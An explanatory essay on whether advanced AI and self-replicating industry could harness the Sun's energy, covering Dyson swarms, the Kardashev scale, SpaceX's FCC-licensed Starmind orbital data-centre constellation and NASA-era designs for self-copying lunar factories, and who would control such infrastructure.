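# Could advanced AI reshape the solar system, and who would control it?

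## The energy and matter at stake, and what AI would add

Astronomical engineering is construction that uses the matter or energy of whole moons, planets or stars. Nobody has attempted it. Physicists have written about it since at least 1960, mostly as something that older civilisations around other stars might have done and that telescopes might detect. It has since entered the literature on artificial intelligence. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might design such projects and direct robots to build them. This raises the questions of whether the projects are possible and who would decide what they were for. The proposals range from data centres in Earth orbit to the settlement of other galaxies, and most start from the same few figures.

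### The Sun's output

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of that, or one part in 2.2 billion, based on figures in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which is an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight reaching Earth is roughly 9,000 times that amount, and the Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times it.

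Almost all of this energy misses the planets and leaves the solar system. On Earth, waste heat would limit growth in energy use well before the supply of sunlight did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of fusion plants that generate half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, about 4,500 times present energy use. Their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even without adding greenhouse gases. Collectors in space can radiate their waste heat away from Earth, as long as people use the power there rather than beaming it all back.

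The Kardashev scale, published by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev in 1964, ranks civilisations by power use. The Centauri Dreams article *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reproduces his wording. Type I was near the level Earth had already reached, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II harnesses the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷. Popular accounts often describe Type I as using all the sunlight that reaches a planet, which is far more power than Kardashev's figure. Carl Sagan later proposed a version with decimals, in which Type 1 is 10¹⁶ watts and each further whole number multiplies the power by ten billion. For a power P in watts, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10. This gives 0.73 for world energy supply in 2025 and 2.06 for the whole Sun. The scale does not measure who controls the power, so a Type II civilisation could be thousands of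 rival states or a single machine.

### Dyson's proposal

Kardashev's example of Type II was a "Dyson sphere", named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. In a 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, Dyson suggested a way to look for aliens who were not trying to send signals. He argued that a species whose industry kept growing would eventually run short of matter and energy, and would surround its star to catch all the light. The star would disappear from view, but its energy would still have to escape as heat. A structure at 200 to 300 kelvin would glow in the infrared at around 10 microns, a wavelength that Earth's atmosphere lets through.

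Dyson argued in one paragraph that such a sphere was physically possible. Industry growing at 1% a year expands by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough for a habitat and its machinery. The argument shows that the orders of magnitude are compatible, but it is far from a construction plan. Dyson wrote that he was not predicting this for our solar system. Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) recalls a 2008 interview in which he called the sphere "a little joke".

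The name has misled people ever since. When readers took Dyson to mean a solid shell, he replied that a shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had in mind a swarm of objects on independent orbits. Wright (2020) explains why in *Dyson Spheres*. A uniform hollow sphere and a star inside it exert no net gravitational pull on each other, because the pulls from all parts of the sphere cancel. The pressure of sunlight also cancels, for a closed surface of any shape. Nothing therefore keeps the shell centred, so a small disturbance would set it drifting towards the star unless engines pushed it back.

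Strength is the worse problem. A shell does not orbit, so the star pulls every part of it inwards, and the shell must be stiff enough not to buckle. Wright's condition for the stiffness of the material is E ≳ GMρ/ΔR, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the star, ρ the density of the shell and ΔR its thickness. For a shell 10 metres thick with the density of water, E must be at least about 10¹³ gigapascals, whatever the shell's radius. Carbyne, the strongest known material, falls short by nine orders of magnitude.

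A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star as planets do and together capture much of its light. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) points out that a swarm delivers power from the first collector onwards, and that its builders can use part of that power to make more. A swarm still needs upkeep, and critics have objected that a spherical one is unstable. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), which reports a search through infrared satellite data, responds that the collectors could steer, perhaps with solar sails.

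How much matter a swarm needs depends mostly on how thick the collectors are. Dyson's habitable layer would use up Jupiter. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) estimates that a layer one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Wright calculates that at about 0.8 grams per square metre, comparable to the thinnest gold leaf, the push of sunlight on a sheet equals the pull of the Sun's gravity, and anything lighter blows away. A complete sphere of such film at Earth's distance would have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a little less than the asteroid Vesta. Dyson's habitat would need ten million times as much matter as that film, so anyone who proposes a swarm has to settle the thickness before choosing what to dismantle.

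### Growth by doubling

Ordinary construction would never produce a swarm. The 2023 estimate puts the total area of solar panels in Earth orbit at very roughly 0.1 square kilometres, enough to block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light. Plans for a swarm therefore rely on self-replicating industry, made up of machines that can build more of themselves from local materials and energy. The time such an industry takes to double its capacity is its doubling time. After n doublings, its capacity is 2ⁿ times what it was at the start, so ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold and forty multiply it about a trillionfold.

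World energy use would have to double thirteen times from its present level to equal all the sunlight falling on Earth, and forty-four times to equal the Sun's output. How long that takes depends only on how quickly energy use doubles.

| Doubling time | Basis | 13 doublings (sunlight reaching Earth) | 44 doublings (whole Sun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | Dyson's 1% annual growth | 900 years | 3,100 years |
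| 41 years | Growth of world energy supply in 2025, 1.7% | 530 years | 1,800 years |
| 1 year | Illustration | 13 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | Illustration | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |

A swarm that grows by doubling would catch a negligible share of the Sun's light for most of its growth. Ten doublings before completion, it would catch about a thousandth. Starting from the solar panels now in orbit, a full swarm would take about sixty-three doublings.

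The short doubling times are conjecture. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an automated economy could double its output every few years or even months, based on how fast people now build factories and robots. It treats bacteria and other biological replicators as a hint that days or weeks might be possible. World energy demand, by comparison, has grown sixfold in 75 years, or about two and a half doublings. No existing factory can copy itself. A factory's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make without imports, and without full closure it can grow only as fast as its supply line allows.

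### What AI would supply

AI might shorten the doubling time, though it cannot change the Sun's output or the number of doublings. Its advocates expect it to speed up each doubling by supplying research and labour and by making it possible to work far from Earth without people.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort was on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The AI figure is so high because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year while the computing power available to run models rose 2.5-fold. Once AI research effort matches human effort, the total grows at close to the AI rate. The paper's growth model assumes that new ideas get harder to find and that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In that model, a century of technological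 progress in ten years requires a 600-fold rise in research effort, and the paper's conservative scenario yields a ten-million-fold rise. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The projected rise is still far larger, but the size of that allowance is an assumption that nobody has tested by measurement.

Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so adding more machines eventually leads to a shortage of workers. Robots that could do nearly all skilled manual work would end that shortage and allow industry to expand itself. No such robots existed when the paper appeared in March 2025. It compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", but noted that they were improving fast.

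Distance is the remaining difficulty. Light takes almost an hour to travel round a circle the size of Earth's orbit, so nobody on Earth could steer every collector or free a jammed excavator in real time, and a crew on site would need air, food and shielding. Pomeroy's *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* describes a 2012 lecture in which the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong assigned the whole job, starting with the mining of Mercury, to self-replicating robots. Digging, welding and repair may not require superintelligence, since reliable machines that can cope with surprises might be enough. Greater intelligence would help mainly with design.

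An objection to all this is that energy, materials, heat and testing time set the pace, and that more intelligence does little about them. Some of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has strong commercial reasons to play the objection down. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, accepts that electricity, chip fabrication or grid expansion may hold back AI itself. It adds that AI able to design its own successors would not immediately change industrial production. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If design takes nine-tenths of the time on a project and AI reduces that to nothing, the project goes only ten times faster.

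The objection is stronger for some parts of building a swarm than for others. Dyson estimated that dismantling Jupiter would take the energy the Sun radiates in 800 years. Gravity sets that figure, so ingenuity can't lower it, but a good designer would choose a smaller body and thinner collectors. Testing is harder to get round, because it takes a long time to learn whether a collector lasts twenty years near the Sun, and a self-replicating factory copies its faults. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that abundant AI labour would design better experiments, run more of them in parallel and replace many with simulations. That helps except where each test has to wait for the one before. The objection therefore implies a minimum doubling time, though nobody knows how long it is. This doesn't rule the project out, since even at ten years per doubling, forty-four doublings would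 take 440 years, about a quarter of the time at the present growth rate of energy supply.

### AI in late 2026

AI systems now carry out long software and research tasks, though people still choose most of the goals. Forecasts of what comes next differ by decades. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of task models can complete has been doubling about every four months, from four minutes of human work in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. If the trend continues, Anthropic says, models could complete tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports slower forecasts from a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most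 of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave 2047. The survey uses a demanding definition of a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These forecasters may be too cautious, since the median expert expected the length of task models can complete with 80% reliability, a stricter METR measure, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later forecast from the AI Futures group, moved the group's already early dates slightly closer. Neither Anthropic's task lengths nor the panel's definition covers physical work, so even the early dates are little guide to when robots could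 run a mine.

### Three meanings of control

"Control" of a swarm or a planet can mean legal title, physical command of the machines, or the power to exclude others. Legal title is a right that courts or governments recognise, such as ownership of a satellite or a licence to operate it. Physical command belongs to whoever can give the machines instructions that they carry out, which may be the owner, an intruder or the AI system that runs them. The power to exclude means being able to keep rivals away from a site, an orbit or a supply of light.

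One party can hold any of these without the others. If an intruder takes over a company's satellites, the company still owns them but no longer commands them. An operator that both owns and commands its satellites may be unable to stop a competitor from launching into a neighbouring orbit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the opposite case, in which a leading country or company builds huge solar farms on the high seas or in space and gains a presence that others find hard to challenge, even if its legal position is doubtful. Collectors close to the Sun would also shade those farther out, so they could deprive other users of light even if their owner claimed no territory.

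## A million data-centre satellites: SpaceX's Starmind licence

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to put up to a million data centres into Earth orbit. The AI industry is short of data centres, which on the ground are buildings full of computers. SpaceX proposed to use satellites instead, each making its own electricity from sunlight. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which opened the application to public comment, quotes the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

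The FCC granted most of the request on 25 November 2026, by which time the network was called Starmind. The regulator also adopted SpaceX's language. ABC Color's *EEUU autoriza a SpaceX a lanzar un millón de satélites* (2026) quotes an FCC statement that the system promises to bring humanity closer to using the full power of the Sun.

### What the FCC granted

The FCC regulates radio, and the licence mainly allows SpaceX to use radio as a backup. Starmind satellites are to exchange data by laser with each other and with Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, which passes the traffic to the ground. If the lasers fail, operators can use radio to check a satellite's condition, track it and send it commands. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the FCC's order gives SpaceX frequencies for this as long as it avoids interfering with other authorised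 users and accepts interference from them. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026) adds that SpaceX must stop transmitting at once if it receives a documented complaint of interference. The FCC thought it very unlikely that all the lasers would fail together and leave a million satellites using the radio band.

SpaceX had asked for altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, but the FCC's order covers six bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. The FCC accepted the company's plan for avoiding debris in the two bands below 600 kilometres. The other four start at 686 kilometres or higher, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it places satellites there.

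How SpaceX will dispose of dead satellites is still unsettled. The FCC normally requires satellites at these heights to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wanted the option of moving some of them to higher disposal orbits around the Earth, or into orbit around the Sun. In a technical attachment to its application, SpaceX said it had not yet chosen the altitudes of the Earth disposal orbits, but that a satellite left there would take more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 kilometres. The company later submitted results from high-speed impact tests. According to *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), SpaceX used these to argue that the light, flexible solar panels would shed little debris in a collision, and that the dangerous parts were the dense ones, such as batteries and engines. The FCC found the information insufficient and put off the decision.

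*Орбита не резиновая* also reports, from SpaceX's documents, that 998,240 satellites would occupy the four upper bands. If that is correct, the FCC has accepted a debris plan for fewer than 2,000 of the million satellites, and SpaceX would need further approval to meet even the first large deadline.

SpaceX must meet the deadlines to keep its licence. It had asked for an exemption from the usual ones. The FCC instead set a schedule that requires only one working satellite by 25 November 2033, after which the required number rises very steeply. The table shows how fast SpaceX would have to launch if it did no more than the licence requires. It assumes satellites of four tonnes, the top of the expected range, and 100 tonnes per flight of Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing.

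| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites operating | Launched per day since the previous deadline | Starship flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | n/a | n/a |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 137 | 5 to 6 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 365 | 15 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 | 27 |

SpaceX intends to start earlier. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that the company's flotation documents gave 2028 as the earliest date for the first satellites. At an even pace from then until the last deadline, SpaceX would have to launch about 210 satellites a day, on eight or nine flights. Starlink has grown by about four satellites a day since 2019.

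The deadlines may not be firm. Amazon's licence for a rival internet constellation required half of its 3,232 satellites to be in orbit by 30 July 2026. Amazon was going to miss that date, so the FCC waived it but imposed a 20-month penalty affecting the company's spectrum, according to Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026). A company that has launched a few hundred thousand satellites by 2040 would have a strong case for similar treatment.

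### The objections

The FCC received more than 1,500 comments. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned it to refuse the licence, and it rejected all three petitions.

Amazon argued that the plan wasn't real. In its petition, quoted in Crisolago's *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites*, it said that deployment "would take more than 220 years". That assumes about 4,500 satellites a year, which is three times Starlink's average so far but only about a seventeenth of the rate SpaceX would need to finish by 2040. Amazon also argued that every other operator in low orbit would have to plan around a constellation that might never exist. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, answered in March that Amazon should worry about its own deadline, which it was about to miss by roughly 1,000 satellites. His criticism was fair, and Amazon,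 as a competitor, had an obvious interest in the outcome, but he did not address the planning problem. SpaceX's deadlines address it only partly, since the company can hold its place until 2033 with nothing in orbit.

The petitions also raised the risks of collisions, failed disposals and injuries from falling debris. The FCC relied on SpaceX's commitments to address these risks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, these commitments include releasing satellites at low altitude and raising only those that work, so that the rest fall back quickly. In its attachment, SpaceX promises that a satellite will dodge whenever the chance of a collision exceeds one in 100,000, a threshold ten times stricter than the usual one.

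The FCC's limits apply to each satellite, so the total number of accidents they allow grows with the size of the fleet. An operator must keep the chance that a satellite hits a large object below one in 1,000 over its lifetime. A million satellites that only just met this standard would have about a thousand collisions. The limit for a strike by small debris that leaves a satellite unable to dispose of itself is one in 100, which would allow about ten thousand derelicts. These limits are maximums, and operators may count the collision risk as zero while a satellite can still steer. SpaceX's record is far better than the limits require, with one reported low-velocity event that produced debris in seven years of running more than 10,000 satellites. The same rate across Starmind would still give about a hundred such events, at altitudes where debris takes much longer to fall.

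Astronomers had other worries, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) describes. Larger satellites look brighter, and at higher altitudes they stay in sunlight for more of the night. Their waste heat would add to the background that infrared telescopes must see through, and their electronics could leak radio noise into the bands that radio telescopes use. The American Astronomical Society credited SpaceX with dimming its Starlink satellites, but called Starmind "a fundamentally different initiative". The FCC replied that SpaceX had promised to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, which funds many US observatories, and that this was enough for optical astronomy. The society pointed out that the licence does not formally require this coordination.

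The FCC said it had no authority over pollution from launches and re-entries. According to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica, the FCC relied on a policy change from October 2026. Under that policy, activity in space happens outside US territory, so the law that requires environmental reviews of federal decisions does not apply to it. The FCC's position leaves open how tens of thousands of launches, and the burning up of several million tonnes of satellites, would affect the upper atmosphere.

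### How one satellite works

Each satellite spans 70 to 75 metres unfolded, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The computers sit in a rack in the middle, hardened against radiation. Large solar wings generate up to 250 kilowatts, and a smaller set of panels sheds the heat. At peak output, about 4,000 of these satellites would match a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground.

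Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre, so solar cells that convert a quarter of it need some 735 square metres to make 250 kilowatts. Many of the satellites would use sun-synchronous orbits, which pass close to the poles and turn through the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. A satellite in such an orbit that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time. The satellites in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator would pass through the Earth's shadow on every circuit.

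Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. On the ground, air or water carries that heat away, but in a vacuum it can leave only as infrared radiation. Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, a critic of Musk's space plans, who told the Associated Press that "it's not going to happen", partly because of "basic physical limits" on shedding heat this way. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also listed heat as a major challenge in an April 2026 report, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

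Cooling constrains the design but doesn't rule it out. A surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates a power P = εσAT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. New Atlas gives the radiators an area of 110 square metres, and they radiate from both faces. If that figure counts one face, they must run at about 113°C to shed the peak load of 250 kilowatts. 24 Канал's *Ілону Маску дозволили запустити на орбіту мільйон центрів обробки даних Starmind* gives a larger radiator, 160 square metres, and an average load of 175 kilowatts. That radiator would run at about 79°C at peak load and 49°C at average load. The chips have to be hotter than the radiator, and most chips should stay below about 100°C, so the smaller radiator looks too small for sustained peak load,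 while the larger one is workable. Sunlight and heat from the Earth would raise all these temperatures somewhat. The radiator area that has to be launched grows in proportion to the computing power.

The repair problem is harder to solve by adding area. SpaceX says in its attachment that its satellites will not manoeuvre close to other spacecraft, so no Starmind craft will visit another to replace a failed part. A technician on the ground can replace a failed processor in minutes, but one that fails in orbit will stay out of service until the satellite burns up.

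### Whether it pays

SpaceX argues that sunlight is free and nearly constant in orbit, and that the satellites need no water, grid connection or planning permission. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to the objectors, relies on the surging demand for AI computing. But the launches have to be paid for. HeadTopics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*, an aggregated news report, says orbital data centres become viable at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, and that reaching that price would take 1,800 Starship flights at a near-daily pace.

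Even at $200 per kilogram, launching a four-tonne satellite would cost $800,000. Running its computers at 175 kilowatts for a year takes about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $153,000 on the ground at ten cents each. The savings on electricity would therefore take about five years to cover the launch alone. At $1,000 per kilogram they would take twenty-six years, and no operator will keep AI chips for that long. A lighter satellite would cost proportionally less to launch, and more expensive electricity on the ground would increase the savings. But the chips have to be paid for in either place, and SpaceX also has to build the satellite around them.

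Launching a million four-tonne satellites would cost $800 billion at the target price and take 40,000 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. The 1,800 flights that HeadTopics cites would carry 45,000 satellites. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would still have to replace 200,000 a year after 2040, which would take about 22 flights a day.

So cheap electricity is a weak reason to put computers in orbit. A better one is that developers on Earth may get the electricity late or not at all. They need power plants, substations and land-use permits, and they face local opposition, according to New Atlas. CBS News reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. If a company has billions of dollars' worth of chips and cannot get power for them on Earth, paying $800,000 to run a set of them in orbit may be worth it. Whether it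 is depends on how long the shortage lasts, and new power stations could shorten it. SpaceX has an incentive to predict a long shortage, because it promoted the project to investors before its flotation in June 2026.

The plan doesn't require superintelligence. Human engineers are designing the satellites, and factories on Earth will make them. Demand for AI might justify the expense. Better AI could also cut the cost of design and manufacture, though it would not reduce the mass of a radiator.

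### How far this is from the Sun's full power

A million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would have a combined power of 250 gigawatts. That is a lot of electricity for one company, a little over 1% of the world's average energy supply, but only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. Adding it to present energy use would raise humanity's rating of 0.73 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale by less than a thousandth of a point. Starmind's power would have to double about fifty times to reach the level of a Type II civilisation.

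SpaceX could not build a Dyson swarm by adding more satellites of the same kind, because a swarm has to orbit the Sun. Satellites that filled the whole sky 1,000 kilometres above the Earth would catch about one part in 1.6 billion of the Sun's light and leave the Earth in the dark. The claim to be a first step is best read as a claim about industry. A company that could build and launch several hundred power-generating satellites a day, and run them without people on board, would have learned a good part of what the early stages of a swarm require, though it would still be making every satellite on Earth.

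### Who controls Starmind

SpaceX would own and command the satellites. It would send most commands over Starlink, which it also owns, so an outside government or customer would have no obvious point at which to intervene. The backup radio link has no priority over other users. This is a weakness in an emergency channel, but it doesn't give anyone else command of the satellites.

Musk largely controls SpaceX. He held 85.1% of the votes before the company floated in June 2026. Issuing new stock in a flotation dilutes existing holdings, but if he kept all his shares, the new ones would have had to carry 70% as many votes as all the existing ones combined to bring him below half. Flotations seldom add nearly that many votes. Public shareholders can complain or sell their shares, but they are unlikely to outvote him on what the satellites compute or for whom.

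The only decision-maker outside SpaceX was one national regulator, the FCC. Courtney Reinhard, the head of its Space Bureau, signed an order that affects anyone who uses low orbit or looks through it. The first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones (Boucher 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*), but Canada had no vote. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the United States bears international responsibility for what its companies do in space, but no international body had to approve the constellation. The FCC can enforce its conditions through the licence, and SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often they had to avoid another object. Carr has presented the project as a matter of American leadership in superintelligence, so his agency seems unlikely to revoke the licence over a missed deadline.

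The licence does not give SpaceX the right to keep others out. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, has applied to launch its own orbital data centres and is waiting for an answer. Google has announced a project to explore the idea. In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first twelve of a planned 2,800 computing satellites in May 2025.

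In practice, though, whoever fills an orbit first makes it less useful to everyone else. About 17,000 satellites operate today, according to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*. A newcomer after 2040 might have to fit its satellites among a million of SpaceX's and negotiate with SpaceX over who moves. This would be a first-mover advantage, a gain from starting early that a later starter cannot easily match. Amazon's complaint was about a version of this advantage that begins before launch. The advantage is limited, because other altitudes remain open, rivals can still build on the ground, and a foreign government need not accept the FCC's view of who was there first.

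Musk also has a personal reason to go well beyond the licence. One of his share awards from SpaceX requires 100 terawatts of computing capacity, which is 400 times what the full constellation would provide and about five times the world's present energy supply. Reaching that would take 400 million satellites like Starmind's, weighing up to 1.6 billion tonnes in total. Launching them from Earth would take 16 million Starship flights, which is why plans on this scale involve making satellites on the Moon.

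## Self-replicating factories on the Moon

Lifting a tonne clear of the Moon's gravity takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth. The Moon also has no air, so a track on the ground could launch cargo into space without a rocket. Its soil contains silicon, aluminium and iron, which are useful for solar panels and radiators. But the Moon has no industry, and a full set of mines, smelters and machine shops would be far too heavy to send. The usual proposal is to send one small factory and have it build the others.

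### How a factory would copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the mid-twentieth century that a machine can copy itself without logical contradiction. He imagined one that followed instructions on a tape, picked parts out of a "sea" of spares, joined them into a duplicate, and then copied the tape into it. A lunar factory would also have to make the parts from soil.

A NASA team spent ten weeks in the summer of 1980 designing a self-replicating lunar factory, and Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The first factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tonnes. After landing, its robots would put up a temporary solar array and level the site. Paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a basalt floor 120 metres across. Mining robots similar to front loaders would dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor and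 haul the soil to a chemical plant. The plant would sort the mineral grains with an electric field, then use hydrofluoric acid to extract metals, silicon and oxygen.

Casting machines would make parts from iron, aluminium and molten rock, and lasers would cut them to size. Assembly robots would build the parts into new machines and install them at the edge of the floor, which would spread outwards over the filled-in pit. A canopy of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

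| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | 15 to 76 |
| Parts manufacture | 0.1 to 20 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6 to 7 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |

The team chose both the 100 tonnes and the copying time of one year as plausible round numbers, then estimated the parts to see whether they fitted. The parts add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which is roughly consistent with the 100-tonne figure.

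If each factory makes one copy of itself per working year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, including one to set up the first. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night, so this would take two decades. Together, the 512 factories would make 51,200 tonnes a year. The study also gives a figure of about a million tonnes a year for the same period, assuming that all the machines work together on each new factory and that each factory contributes as soon as it is finished. Covering the whole Moon would take three billion factories, which would take about 65 calendar years to build at the slower rate of one copy per working year.

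### Why closure decides the matter

All these figures assume full closure, with no imported parts. This is difficult because some common industrial materials are very scarce in lunar soil. Copper, for example, makes up about 14 parts per million, so a plant that recovered 93% of it would have to process 75 tonnes of soil for each kilogram of copper. The NASA design instead uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

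The team calculated how much digging different designs would need. A factory built from only 18 chemical elements would use 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. One that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost three tonnes. Yet every design could get more than 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, and most of the extra digging was for the last few per cent. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10% of the materials as "vitamins", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that closure of 90 to 96% was achievable.

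At 96% closure, a 100-tonne copy of the factory needs only four tonnes from Earth, but the imports double each time the number of factories doubles.

| Doublings | Factories | Total mass (tonnes) | Imports for the latest doubling (tonnes) | All imports after the seed (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 64 | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 4,092 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |

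Ten doublings look feasible. If a Starship can land 100 tonnes on the Moon, 41 landings would carry all the imports. Twenty doublings would take about 42,000 landings, half of them during the last doubling.

Unless closure is complete, growth stops being exponential once the supply line reaches its limit. A fleet that landed 10,000 tonnes a year could support 250,000 tonnes of new factories a year at 96% closure, or a million tonnes at 99%, however quickly the factories could copy themselves.

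### Starting smaller, and the problem of chips

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed working in stages towards full closure, where machines make all their own parts. The first generation would be 7.7 tonnes of equipment, including excavators, 3D printers and three humanoid robots operated from Earth. These machines would be too simple to copy themselves, but they would use poor lunar alloys to build a second generation that was 2.5 times as heavy and less efficient. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with machines from the 1700s and working forward, except that engineers on Earth already know how to make everything that comes next. The sixth generation would reach full closure.

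In their model, with two years between generations, builders who ran the machines at full speed would land 41 tonnes in total and finish with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and up to 100,000 robots. At half speed, they would land 12 tonnes and finish with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In both cases, the industry could then keep growing without imports.

Computer chips are the hardest things to make. They weigh little, but the equipment that makes them is heavy and very precise, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. In the model, lunar industry makes 90% of its own electronics in the third generation and 100% by the sixth. In a version where chips always come from Earth, the mass of the shipments grows exponentially. By the paper's estimate, launching the chips alone would become too expensive within a few decades.

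Their answer is that robots will eventually build lithography machines on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". The model assumes this. On Earth, those machines depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers, which the robots would need to replace along with the final assembly line. Early lunar chips would be cruder than Earth's. They might be good enough for an excavator, but a company selling AI computing would still want the best chips available.

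The model also assumes that each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, when commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speeds, one generation could take up to ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts, which would be much quicker. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying the robots' operators. A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), put the cost of developing the hardware and running a lunar outpost at less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station partners.

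### The mass driver and Musk's plan

A mass driver is an electromagnetic track that launches material from a surface without rocket propellant. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed one for the Moon in 1974, according to David in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*. O'Neill wanted to launch baseball-sized lumps of ore into space, where builders would turn them into colonies and solar power satellites. He, Henry Kolm and student volunteers built a prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Later prototypes indicated that a track 160 metres long could launch material off the Moon. The group believed one several kilometres long could deliver 600,000 tons a year. In 2023 Robert Peterkin of General Atomics, which makes electromagnetic launchers, recommended adapting the system that launches aircraft from the carrier Gerald R. Ford.

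Launching material from the Moon requires a modest amount of energy. Reaching the Moon's escape speed of 2.4 kilometres a second takes 0.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, before losses. A four-tonne satellite with 250 kilowatts of solar panels could generate the energy for its own launch in about thirteen hours.

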